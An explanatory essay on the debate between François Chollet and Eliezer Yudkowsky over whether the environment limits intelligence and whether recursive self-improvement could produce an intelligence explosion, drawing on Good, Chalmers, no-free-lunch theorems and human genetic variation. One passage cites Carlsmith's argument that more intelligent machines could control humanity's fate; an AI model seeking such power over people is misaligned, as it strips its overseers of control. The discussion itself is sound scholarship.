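# Is intelligence limited by the environment rather than by the brain? The argument and the replies

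## What the dispute is about

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which machines able to design better machines improve themselves rapidly and far surpass human intelligence. Whether one could happen depends partly on how much any mind would gain from a better brain if its environment stayed the same. Some sceptics think it would gain very little. The best-known statement of this view is the 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about self-improving machines since the 1990s, answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky holds that intelligence can go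 far beyond the human level.

In this dispute, "environment" means everything outside a mind that the mind depends on, including its upbringing, the problems it meets, its tools and culture, the data it can learn from, and its chances to try things out.

### Good's argument

Both sides start from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good called a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and people would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

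In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains why a machine that designs better than people do should be able to design something better than itself. Suppose people design a machine that is more intelligent than they are. Because it is better at design, it can produce a machine more intelligent than the best one people can produce. Since people produced it, it can therefore produce a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine.

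This gives a sequence of ever more intelligent machines but leaves the size of the steps open. A sequence can rise at every step and still stay below a limit. For example, 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on never reaches 2. It therefore helps to separate the loop from its possible outcomes, one of which is an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) does this by using "recursive self-improvement" to mean the loop, in which AI systems improve themselves or build better successors, even if the gains quickly fizzle out.

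Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be AI of at least human level; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person; and soon after that there will be superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. By "soon" he means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing (a disaster, a loss of interest, a deliberate ban) keeps the systems from using the capacities they have. Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree mostly about the last premise. They also disagree about Chalmers's explicit assumption that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. Chollet doesn't accept this, because he thinks intelligence exists only relative to a body, an environment and a set of problems.

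Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). He was wrong about the date, which counts against him as a forecaster but doesn't weaken the argument, since no step in it depends on a date.

Brain size matters to the argument because biology seems to have limited it for reasons unrelated to thinking. On the usual account, a baby's skull has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and pregnancy has to end before the fetus needs more energy than she can supply. An adult's brain also uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy, though it makes up only about a fiftieth of the body's weight. These pressures would have kept the human brain near its present size even if a larger one would have been much more useful. Birth doesn't limit the size of a machine, and its builders can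 add processors for as long as they can pay for the chips and electricity. Machines do have physical limits, but Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. If a larger brain means more intelligence, machines could continue to improve beyond the human limit.

### The sceptical claim

What a mind can do depends mostly on its environment, so a better brain in the same environment would do only a little more. Machines that redesign their own brains would therefore soon be limited by their environment, and from then on they would improve no faster than it does.

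Chollet writes, in a line that Yudkowsky quotes, that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits the result, however much the other inputs grow. For example, a bakery with one oven won't double its bread by hiring a second baker.

Chollet and Yudkowsky disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Chollet concedes that civilisation as a whole may eventually produce machines more intelligent than any single person. Yudkowsky says he knows of no serious writer on the subject who thinks that a mind can solve problems independently of its situation. They still disagree about how much the environment holds back a better brain, and for how long.

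### Three meanings of "bounded by the environment"

It is hard to make progress on that question while "bounded" has several meanings at once. There are at least three.

The environment may limit what a mind *develops into*. Even a clever girl will not learn to read if she grows up where nobody writes. Her brain is capable of reading, but she has no books or teacher.

A problem may also set a ceiling on how well any mind can do at it. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses the example of noughts and crosses. Two people who have practised for an afternoon will draw every game. A superintelligence would draw against them too, because no amount of intelligence beats an opponent who makes no mistakes. Chance also sets ceilings. Nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run, and the error that remains even for a perfect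 reasoner is the irreducible error. The distance between human performance and the best performance any mind could reach is the headroom, which is zero in noughts and crosses. In chess, Hutter points out, a perfect strategy exists in theory (search every line of play to the end of the game), but the search is too long to carry out, so players can keep getting closer to the ceiling without reaching it.

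Or the environment may limit what a mind *gets done in the world*. A doctor suspects an infection and sends a swab to the laboratory, where the bacteria take two days to grow. A much cleverer doctor might guess better what to test for, but she would still wait two days for the result. Lack of equipment or permission can also limit what people do, since a surgeon cannot operate without an operating theatre. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) builds a theory around this point. It traces an agent's effect on the world to its intelligence, its knowledge and its control, which is the set of actions that its permissions, tools and physical access allow. An agent that can neither act nor communicate has next to no effect on anything outside it, even if its intelligence and knowledge are perfect.

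An argument for one of these limits does not establish the others. Suppose no human brain becomes intelligent without human company. A machine would then presumably need something to learn from too, but we could not infer from this how intelligent it would become if it had plenty to learn from.

Ceilings differ from one problem to another, so the lack of headroom in noughts and crosses is not evidence about the headroom in drug design. Even where the ceiling on quality is low, the effect can be very large. A machine that translated no better than a good human translator would still transform the trade if it ran in a million copies. The doctor's two-day wait shows that the world can be slow, but a delay is not evidence that she is already as good at diagnosis as anyone could be, or that medicine will stop improving.

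All of this applies to Good's loop, since designing AI systems is itself a problem that has to be solved in some environment. The loop could stall because the machines have nothing new to learn from, or because their designs are approaching the best that mathematics and physics allow. It could also slow to the pace at which factories deliver chips and test runs finish. More chips would help with a chip shortage but not with a design that is already nearly perfect, so it matters which of these limits a sceptic means when saying that the environment will stop an intelligence explosion.

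The boundary between these limits is sometimes unclear. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count either as keeping a system from using a capacity or as a reason to say that it never had the capacity. Most cases in this debate, though, fall clearly enough on one side.

### Size, speed and capability

In these arguments, a "better brain" usually means a larger or faster one. Size is the number of neurons in an animal, or the number of processors and amount of memory in a computer. Speed is how many steps the brain or computer completes per second. Both are supposed to increase capability. Hutter, drawing on a definition he wrote with Shane Legg, describes intelligence in similar terms, as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

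Brain size is a poor guide to that ability, since elephants and sperm whales have much larger brains than people do. What a brain can do also depends on how its parts connect and on what it has learned. Combining many brains can also add less ability than expected. Yudkowsky cites a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player in the world, faced thousands of opponents who planned their moves together in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Kasparov won, although his opponents had thousands of times as much brain matter. Yudkowsky attributes this to the slowness of human speech, which let very little information pass between the players. If he is right, the game is evidence about how well crowds think together, and a single brain a thousand times the size might do much better.

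Speed is a less obvious case. Chalmers treats it as independent of intelligence, so a system that merely runs faster doesn't count as more intelligent. Hutter argues that if everything in a simulated world sped up at the same rate, its inhabitants would notice no change. If only one inhabitant sped up, she would have more time to think about each observation, and her decisions should improve. But by her own clock the observations would arrive more slowly, and there may be a limit to what anyone can extract from limited information. Hutter adds that people are more intelligent than dogs, but not because they are faster. Similarly, Good expected in 1965 that the pulses in a computer would come perhaps a million times faster than those in a brain, but he still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working simultaneously.

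What speed can do is change the timetable. Chalmers reports an old calculation, due to Ray Solomonoff and later to Yudkowsky, about machines that design computers. Say that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of a designer's thinking. If the designers run on those computers, the first doubling takes two years by the calendar, the second takes one year, the third six months, and

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4.

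Speed would become infinite within four years. The laws of physics rule that out, as Chalmers says, though they may allow very large increases in speed.

Another weakness of the sum is that it works only if every part of the cycle speeds up along with the designers. Suppose that each new generation of chips also takes six months to manufacture, however fast anyone thinks. The cycles then last 2½ years, 1½ years, 1 year, 9 months and so on, shrinking towards six months but never below it, so the total time grows without limit instead of settling at four years. Speed still ends up doubling about twice a year, which is extremely fast by ordinary standards, but it never becomes infinite. A single slow step in the environment is therefore enough to prevent infinite speed, but not to reduce progress to the slow, even pace that Chollet expects.

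### Dates of the debate

Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply were both published in 2017. In 2019 Chollet published "On the Measure of Intelligence", which, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In March 2026 he restated part of his case in a short post that compares gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder. Alex Towell quotes the post and disputes it in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. By the autumn of 2026 the argument had moved on to recursive self-improvement in practice. In September the futurist Ramez Naam accepted that AI already helps to improve itself, but estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger for the loop to sustain itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October, also assumes that some version of the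 loop is running, because AI companies report that AI speeds up their own research. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) names several companies that now work on recursive self-improvement, including one called Recursive.

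## The case that surroundings, not brains, set the limit

Chollet calls intelligence "situational" in his 2017 essay. Yudkowsky quotes long passages of the essay in his reply for MIRI, and their argument is roughly as follows.

1. No general intelligence exists, because no way of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems.
2. Every mind we know of is specialised to a body and a way of life. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
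3. A human mind develops only inside a human culture.
4. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet.
5. A brain is therefore one part of a larger system, and improving one part gains little while the others stay the same.
6. So a machine that improved only its own brain would gain little, and no intelligence explosion would follow.

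Externalised cognition is the usual term for thinking that people do with outside things or store in them. Chollet compares a better brain in the same surroundings to a faster conveyor belt in an otherwise unchanged factory. The factory produces no more than before.

If general intelligence doesn't exist, machines have no single quantity to keep increasing, and Good's argument fails at the start. According to the more modest claims about bodies, culture and tools, some minds can do more than others, but most of the difference comes from outside the brain. Someone could therefore think general intelligence exists and still accept Chollet's conclusion.

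### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Chollet says we know for a fact that there is no general intelligence, and he cites the "no free lunch" theorem as proof. The name covers several results by David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, some proved with William Macready.

Their theorem about search starts with a finite set X of places to search and a finite set Y of scores. A problem is a function that gives each place in X a score from Y. A search method checks one place at a time, uses the scores found so far to choose the next place, and never checks the same place twice. Suppose that every function from X to Y is equally likely. Then, after any given number of checks, all search methods have the same probability of having produced any particular sequence of scores. They therefore do equally well on average, by any measure of success calculated from those scores. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems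 in the continuum* (2014) explains informally that a method that beats random search on some functions must do worse than random search, on average, on all the rest.

A similar theorem covers learning from examples. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner gets 50% of unseen items right if we average over every possible way of sorting items into two classes.

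An example with three closed boxes shows why this happens. Suppose each box either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight possible arrangements are equally likely. You want to find a coin in as few tries as possible. In four arrangements, you find one in the first box you open. In two more you find one in the second box, and in one more you find one in the third. In the last arrangement there are no coins. These numbers are the same whatever order you open the boxes in, because the contents of one box tell you nothing about the contents of another.

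Now suppose that whoever fills the boxes never puts a coin in the left-hand one. Four arrangements remain, and anyone who opens the left-hand box first wastes a try. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition for a "no free lunch" result. All search methods do equally well over a finite set of functions if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling any function's scores among the places always gives a function in the set. The original eight arrangements meet this second requirement, but the remaining four don't, because moving a coin from the middle box to the left-hand box produces an arrangement that never occurs. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet it either.

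Chollet summarizes the theorem fairly, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern. One way to measure pattern is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of data. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For k = 11, that is at most one string in 1,024. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, from which nobody could learn anything.

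In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert writes that the theorems are in no sense an argument for treating all problems as equally likely. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the theorem trivial and says that citing it to show the limits of AI is "not a promising sign".

The argument would also imply that a human brain is no more useful than an octopus's, since neither does better than random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. But in our world human brains are far more useful, and they have enabled people to walk on the Moon. Equal averages therefore don't rule out some other brain being far more useful than a human one.

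### One rule for many environments

Yudkowsky uses coin flips to show how one method can do well in many different environments. Laplace's rule of succession is a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. It starts from the assumption that every possible bias is equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Before any flips this gives ½. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 0.67.

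We can compare the rule with two forecasters, one that always gives heads a probability of 50% and one that always gives it 73%. Each forecaster receives a penalty of log₂(1/p) points per flip, where p is the probability it gave to the side that came up. A 50% forecast therefore adds one point per flip, whichever side comes up. The table gives the total penalty after 200 flips of three coins, rounded to whole points.

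| Result of 200 flips | Always 50% | Always 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 heads, 54 tails | 200 | 168 | 172 |
| 100 heads, 100 tails | 200 | 234 | 204 |
| 14 heads, 186 tails | 200 | 358 | 78 |

Laplace's rule does almost as well on the first coin as the forecaster that had the right answer built in. On the fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, it loses about four points. On the third coin, it does far better than either rigid forecaster. The rule has no built-in information about the particular coin and assumes only that the coin has some steady bias.

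Laplace's rule also misses some patterns. If heads and tails alternate, its prediction stays near 50%, while a person soon sees the pattern. For this reason, Yudkowsky ranks people as more general than the rule, meaning that their thinking works in more of the environments our world contains. He ranks Solomonoff induction above people. It is an ideal method of prediction that considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. No ordinary computer could carry it out, but the comparison is useful because it shows that human thinking isn't the most general method conceivable.

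A caution in Wolpert's paper applies to this reply too. Showing that real problems have patterns doesn't show that a given method will find them, because the method has to suit the patterns that occur. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One tests the methods on held-back data and uses whichever did best, while the other uses whichever did worst. Over all possible problems, the second scientist wins as often as the first. Everyone still prefers the first scientist's procedure because they expect methods that have worked to keep working, but Wolpert says nobody has stated this assumption formally.

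So the reply to Chollet also needs evidence that real learners suit the real world, and Goldblum and colleagues provide some. They trained image-recognition neural networks on tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on web pages, which they rearranged into the shape of pictures. The networks still learned enough for the researchers to prove useful limits on their errors on new data, even though the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that came from simple formulas, and even untrained language models with random settings gave higher probability to simpler sequences. The researchers conclude that data from very different fields tend towards simplicity, as do the networks that learn from them. Researchers tend to collect data in which they expect to find something, so this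 is evidence about problems that people care about rather than about all problems, but the problems people care about are the ones that matter for an intelligence explosion.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that it does not, and that people think their intelligence is general when it is highly specialised. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't search through or remember enough lines of play. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the reply from Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any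 finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that with enough time, memory and data, a brain could in principle learn anything computable, because brains are approximately Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer). He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

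LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, limited memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that plays much better isn't hard to write.

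LeCun's side seems right here. What a brain could learn with unlimited time and memory is a poor guide to what it can do in a lifetime. But the chess example is a problem for Chollet's conclusion. LeCun says people play badly because their brains have too little memory and search too slowly. A brain with more memory and speed would play better under the same rules and against the same opponents. The paper also recommends aiming for machines that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. So one can deny that human intelligence is general and still believe that much greater intelligence is possible.

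Chollet's position also became less absolute. His 2019 paper discusses "human-like general intelligence" and calls human thinking general in a limited sense, a phrase that Goldfeder and colleagues criticise as a contradiction in terms. This position is fairly close to Yudkowsky's view that people can solve a very broad class of problems, though not all.

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the journalist Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions and can't be measured on a single scale. For example, a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at many other kinds of thinking. Kelly also thinks that all design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue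 that if a machine divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the share that each task gets approaches zero.

These points don't rule out a machine that is better than people at every kind of thinking they care about, even if no single scale measures them all. There is no uniquely correct way to combine a decathlete's ten results into one measure of athletic ability, but one decathlete can still beat another in all ten events. A decathlete will probably lose a sprint to a specialist sprinter, but can still outrun almost everyone else. Trade-offs also depend on resources, so a machine with twice the memory and energy might improve in every dimension at once. A machine could start the loop in Good's argument with less than that, by being better than people at designing AI systems, even if it remained worse than some animals at other tasks.

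### Minds and their bodies

Chollet's best-known example is a newly created human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. He doubts that it would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. He says human brains have built-in expectations that the body will have hands that can grab, a mouth that can suck, and eyes on a moving head. A baby needs these expectations to begin controlling its body.

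Yudkowsky answers with the coins again. The part of the brain that controls movement may be like the forecaster that always gives 73% and can't learn. Or it may be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted. That rule's first forecast would also be 73%, since (72 + 1)/(72 + 26 + 2) = 0.73, but new flips could change it. If a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time then gave 70 heads in 1,000 flips, the forecast would fall to 143/1,100, or 13%. As Yudkowsky says, it is an empirical question which of these is closer to the truth.

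He also doubts that the answer matters much. People learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, though nothing like them existed when human brains evolved. He expects that a person at a console could learn to control a robot octopus by deliberate practice, even if a baby's brain could not take over an octopus's body. Even if the brain's control of movement is specialised, the rest of the mind need not be equally specialised.

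The example is about what a mind develops into. A brain born into the wrong body may never begin to develop a mind. But the people who build a machine can choose sensors, limbs and training to suit its design, and they can change the design if it doesn't work.

Chollet makes much the same argument about culture as about bodies, and cites children who grew up without human company. Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer and essayist, applies the argument to machines in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his site Idle Words. Children take years to become competent, he says, and more intelligent animals have longer childhoods. He argues that the first AI would have only people to learn from, so it too would develop at a human pace, perhaps over decades. Yudkowsky accepts that a learner needs some experience, but says it doesn't follow that it needs a lot. If a machine could learn to use an octopus's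 body in three days, its need for experience would hardly slow it down. Language models have since shown one way to shorten that childhood, by learning from existing human writing, which they can read far faster than any child can.

### Books, tools and other people

Cegłowski says that if Intel's greatest chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would take centuries to start making microchips again. Their brains would be as good as ever, but they would have no factories, suppliers or measuring instruments. He concludes that intelligence is spread across a civilisation and isn't a property of individual minds.

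The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a society as a "collective brain", in which people copy, combine and improve one another's ideas, so that a large and well-connected population can produce technology that none of its members could have invented alone. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a similar idea to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They attribute human power to technology rather than biology. On that view, having a better brain than ours would not be enough to make a machine powerful, because our own power doesn't come mainly from our brains.

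Barack and Jaegle (2022) defend the same idea on philosophical grounds in *Extended Intelligence*. They consider a battery, a wire and a socket, which can light a bulb together but not singly or in pairs, so the power to light bulbs belongs to the whole system. They argue that intelligence, which they define as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, likewise belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools, its language and the other agents around it. If the context changes, the agent's performance will usually change too. They conclude that there is no common scale on which to compare the intelligence of different agents.

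All this could be true without supporting Chollet's conclusion. A stronger battery makes the bulb brighter even if the wire and socket stay the same. It takes the whole system to light the bulb, but one part can make a large difference to how well the system works. We can also compare two agents in the same context. If two students have the same teacher and library, and only one can follow the proofs, the difference is probably in the students.

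Cegłowski's desert island example has a related weakness. It takes away civilisation and keeps brains the same, whereas Chollet's conclusion is about improving brains while keeping civilisation the same. A chimpanzee with the use of Intel's factories would not make microchips either, so the same reasoning would show that everything depends on brains. These cases show that people need both, but not how much improving either would add.

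In a lecture included in *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan describes a case in which one part of a system did change. In early factories, gears and belts carried power from one large steam engine around the building. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the steam boilers with electric generators, but this didn't work as they had hoped. Electricity brought the benefits they wanted only once they rearranged whole factories around the assembly line, which they could do because they could now send power wherever they needed it. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. All this took about 40 years. Narayanan expects AI to change work similarly, with decades of reorganisation between an invention and its full effects.

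His history gives Chollet some support, since the new source of power achieved little while the rest of the factory stayed the same. But it eventually transformed manufacturing because people rebuilt the factory around it, so the history is better evidence for delay than for a permanent limit. Narayanan also says that his framework holds unless there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, though he isn't very worried about that possibility.

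### The conveyor belt

A faster conveyor belt increases a factory's output only if the belt is the slowest part. If the belt can carry 100 parcels an hour but the packers can fill only 60, making it faster achieves nothing. If it can carry only 40, speeding it up to 60 increases output by half. The analogy works only if the brain is not the slow part of the system. Chollet believes this, but the claims about bodies, culture and tools don't establish it, just as a factory's need for packers doesn't show that they are slower than the belt.

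In an interview from AI Podcast Clips, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says he thinks the brain is not the bottleneck in very intelligent people. He attributes Einstein's achievement to "the meeting of a genius with a big problem at the right time" and says that without the problem Einstein might have remained a patent clerk. He also says that whenever you improve one part of an interdependent system, a new bottleneck appears.

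This last claim is plausible, but it implies that a better brain would help until something else became the limit. If the factory sped up its 40-parcel belt to 100, the packers would become the new bottleneck, but only after output had risen to 60. The gain from a better brain could be small or large. People can also remove bottlenecks, as the factory could by hiring more packers or buying a packing machine. Yudkowsky says that intelligent agents deliberately look for ways round shortages and often find them, which is why the world economy is still growing and didn't run out of wheat in the year 1200.

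Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He says that physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. "Nothing" may be too strong, since they might find something in existing data, but the collider is a reasonable example of something other than the brain limiting progress. Kelly still expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, but he rejects the idea that it would solve major problems almost immediately.

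The brain could be the limiting factor in one field but not in another, and we can't determine which fields those are from a general argument about bodies or culture. Chollet's direct evidence is that most people with very high IQs don't achieve extraordinary things, and that people 10,000 years ago achieved much less with brains as good as ours.

### Civilisation as the builder of AI

Chollet also argues against the self-improvement loop itself. He says that no individual could build an AI system as intelligent as a person. If anyone builds one, it will be civilisation as a whole, with its billions of brains, thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, and all its books and computers. An AI more intelligent than one person would likewise be unable to design its successor alone. It would just join the rest of civilisation in improving AI, as earlier tools did, and Chollet says this wider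 process has so far produced only steady, linear progress.

This points to a real gap in the argument that Chalmers spelled out, which moves from a machine that is more intelligent than people to one that is better than people at designing machines. A large community with specialised tools designs AI systems. A machine could be more intelligent than each member of that community and still be worse at design than all of them together.

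The gap matters less if there are many machines. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wrote about the essay in December 2017, says that simulating a population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery if they outnumbered real people and ran faster. A machine that can't outdo the whole community on its own might do so with a million copies of itself, if there were enough computers to run them. Yudkowsky replies instead that a single system can sometimes go beyond what civilisation has achieved. Chess players had spent centuries on their game and written many books about it before Deep Blue beat the best of them. He asks what makes designing AI different from chess. One possible answer is that a chess program needs nothing from the outside world during a game, whereas AI designers need chips and test runs.

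Barak agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, though not with its title. He accepts that when one person has changed the course of history, intelligence alone was usually not the reason. He also expects future progress to come from better tools and better understanding rather than from simulated geniuses. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating, because scientists use their results to get further results. For example, physicists run simulations on computers, and engineers use quantum physics to build better computers. If Barak is right, progress could keep accelerating even if this feedback loop runs through a whole civilisation and its tools, as Chollet says it does. Yudkowsky, who disagrees with Chollet about almost everything else, broadly accepts that science has advanced at a steady pace in recent history. He blames human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration, and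 wouldn't expect a single machine to have that problem.

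## The case for large headroom above human intelligence

People are far more capable than chimpanzees, so anyone who argues that no mind could be far more capable than people has to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out people. Yudkowsky returns to this test throughout his reply for MIRI. He adapts it from a standard response to the argument that machines can never match human thinking because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof. The response is to ask why the same reasoning doesn't show that human thinking is impossible.

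### The chimpanzee test

The test is to replace "human" with "chimpanzee" and "superhuman machine" with "human" in one of Chollet's arguments. If the premises are still true and the conclusion is now false, the premises can't establish the conclusion.

A chimpanzee's mind is specialised in being a chimpanzee. It depends on a particular body, a mother who raises it and a forest that feeds it, and it is one part of a larger system. Even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets. But facts like these don't limit intelligence to just above the best chimpanzee's, because humans have walked on the Moon.

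Several of Chollet's premises fail the test, including the no-free-lunch theorem, the claim that minds are specialised to bodies, and the claim that every mind is part of a broader system. Two smaller arguments in his essay also fail. The first is that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them, but that should also have kept human brains from doing much better than chimpanzee brains. The second is that people with very high IQs are more likely to suffer from certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky would expect the same of very intelligent chimpanzees, because any biological system is more likely to break down outside its usual range. A premise that fails the test may still be true, but it can't show that the ceiling is near human intelligence without some further claim.

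Chollet's premise about externalised cognition is different, because it stops being true when we substitute chimpanzees for humans. People store knowledge in books, tools and institutions, and chimpanzees do very little of this, so Chollet can say that humans surpassed chimpanzees because knowledge accumulated outside their brains. On this view, our ancestors needed brains just good enough to start accumulating knowledge, and that accumulation produced the rest of our advantage. The substitution test can't show whether this is right, which depends on evidence about apes and human evolution. The test also doesn't refute his claim that the environment is the bottleneck now, since that could be true even if brains were the bottleneck two million years ago.

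The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, considers the argument that machines more intelligent than us could control our fate, as we control the fate of chimpanzees. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. He adds that a single person without education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. One case in which a better mind made an enormous difference is enough for Yudkowsky's test, so the comparison with mice doesn't refute it. But the comparison is a reason to doubt that every large gain in intelligence brings a large gain in power.

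### What human variation can show

Chollet points out that most people with very high IQs don't achieve extraordinary things. Yudkowsky replies that human brains differ too little to show what a much better brain could do. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, and genetics gives us reason to think it had no complex machinery that other brains lack.

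Suppose that a new mental ability needs ten parts, that a different gene builds each part, and that half the population carries each gene. If people inherit the genes independently, the share of people with all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024.

Everyone else has an incomplete set, which does nothing. Natural selection can hardly favour any of these genes, because a gene helps its carrier only if the carrier also has the other nine, and only 1 carrier in 512 does. If the complete set gave people 10% more surviving children, each gene would give its carriers about 0.02% more on average. Sexual reproduction also breaks up complete sets. Suppose a person with all ten genes has a child with a random partner, and the child takes each gene from one parent or the other by chance. The child has a three-in-four chance of getting each gene, but only about a 1 in 18 chance of getting all ten.

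Complex machinery therefore has to evolve one part at a time. A gene that is useful alone spreads until nearly everyone has it, and then a gene that depends on it can spread too. By the time there are ten parts, nearly everyone has all of them. The academic source for this argument is a paper by the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1990). *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* concludes that inherited psychological differences are mostly differences of degree in machinery that everyone shares. Yudkowsky's essay *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* makes the same point with birds, some of which have slightly smoother feathers than others, though all have wings.

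One reader of that essay objected that a gene can spread even if the gene it depends on is present in only 20% of the population. That is true of an ability with two parts, since the new gene would help one carrier in five. But if the ability has ten parts and the other nine are each present in 20% of the population, the new gene would help only about one carrier in two million. The same reader noted that some species come in very different forms. This needn't contradict the argument, because a species can carry the machinery for several forms and switch between them. Tooby and Cosmides mention female ants, which become workers or queens depending on their diet.

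If the genetic argument is right, all human beings share a single design. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of one make and model, with slightly different sizes and ornaments. Nobody could learn from such cars how fast a different kind of vehicle might go. I think this is a good answer to anyone who infers an upper limit on intelligence from the most intelligent people, but it gives no reason to think that a different design would be more intelligent.

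The similarity of human brains doesn't show that improving on them is easy either. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) quotes the AI researcher Katja Grace, who would expect people to differ noticeably in ability however hard it is to improve on the human brain. One explanation for these differences is mutational load, the slightly harmful mutations that everyone carries, some people more than others. If mutational load accounts for most of the variation, the most intelligent people are those whose brains have the fewest faults, and we can learn little from them about how hard it would be to improve on a brain without faults.

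A reader called Carl, commenting on a sceptical post at Econlib (2013), argued that human variation does point to headroom. Many genetic variants affect intelligence, and nobody has all the helpful ones, so someone who had them all would be far more intelligent than anyone on record. Suppose there are 1,000 such variants, each adds the same small amount, and everyone has an even chance of carrying each one. An average person would carry 500, and the luckiest of eight billion people would carry about 600 and still lack 400. This is the closest the debate comes to an argument for headroom from human data, but it assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond any combination anyone has observed.

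### Some experience or a lot

In discussing the octopus's body, Yudkowsky points out that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. The same point applies to Chollet's whole argument. Self-improvement would be slow only if it needed a lot of experience, and Chollet doesn't show that it does.

For a simple problem, we can calculate how much data is needed. Estimating the bias of an unknown coin to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes up to 400 flips, even for a superintelligence, if it knows nothing else about the coin. Those flips would take more than a year at one a day, but less than half a second at one a millisecond. So the need for 400 flips would hold someone up only if the flips were slow.

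So the inference that Yudkowsky rejects is sometimes correct. When observations arrive slowly and nobody can speed them up, collecting even a modest amount of data takes a long time. Chollet would have to show that most problems that matter for self-improvement are like this, which a general argument that minds depend on their surroundings doesn't do.

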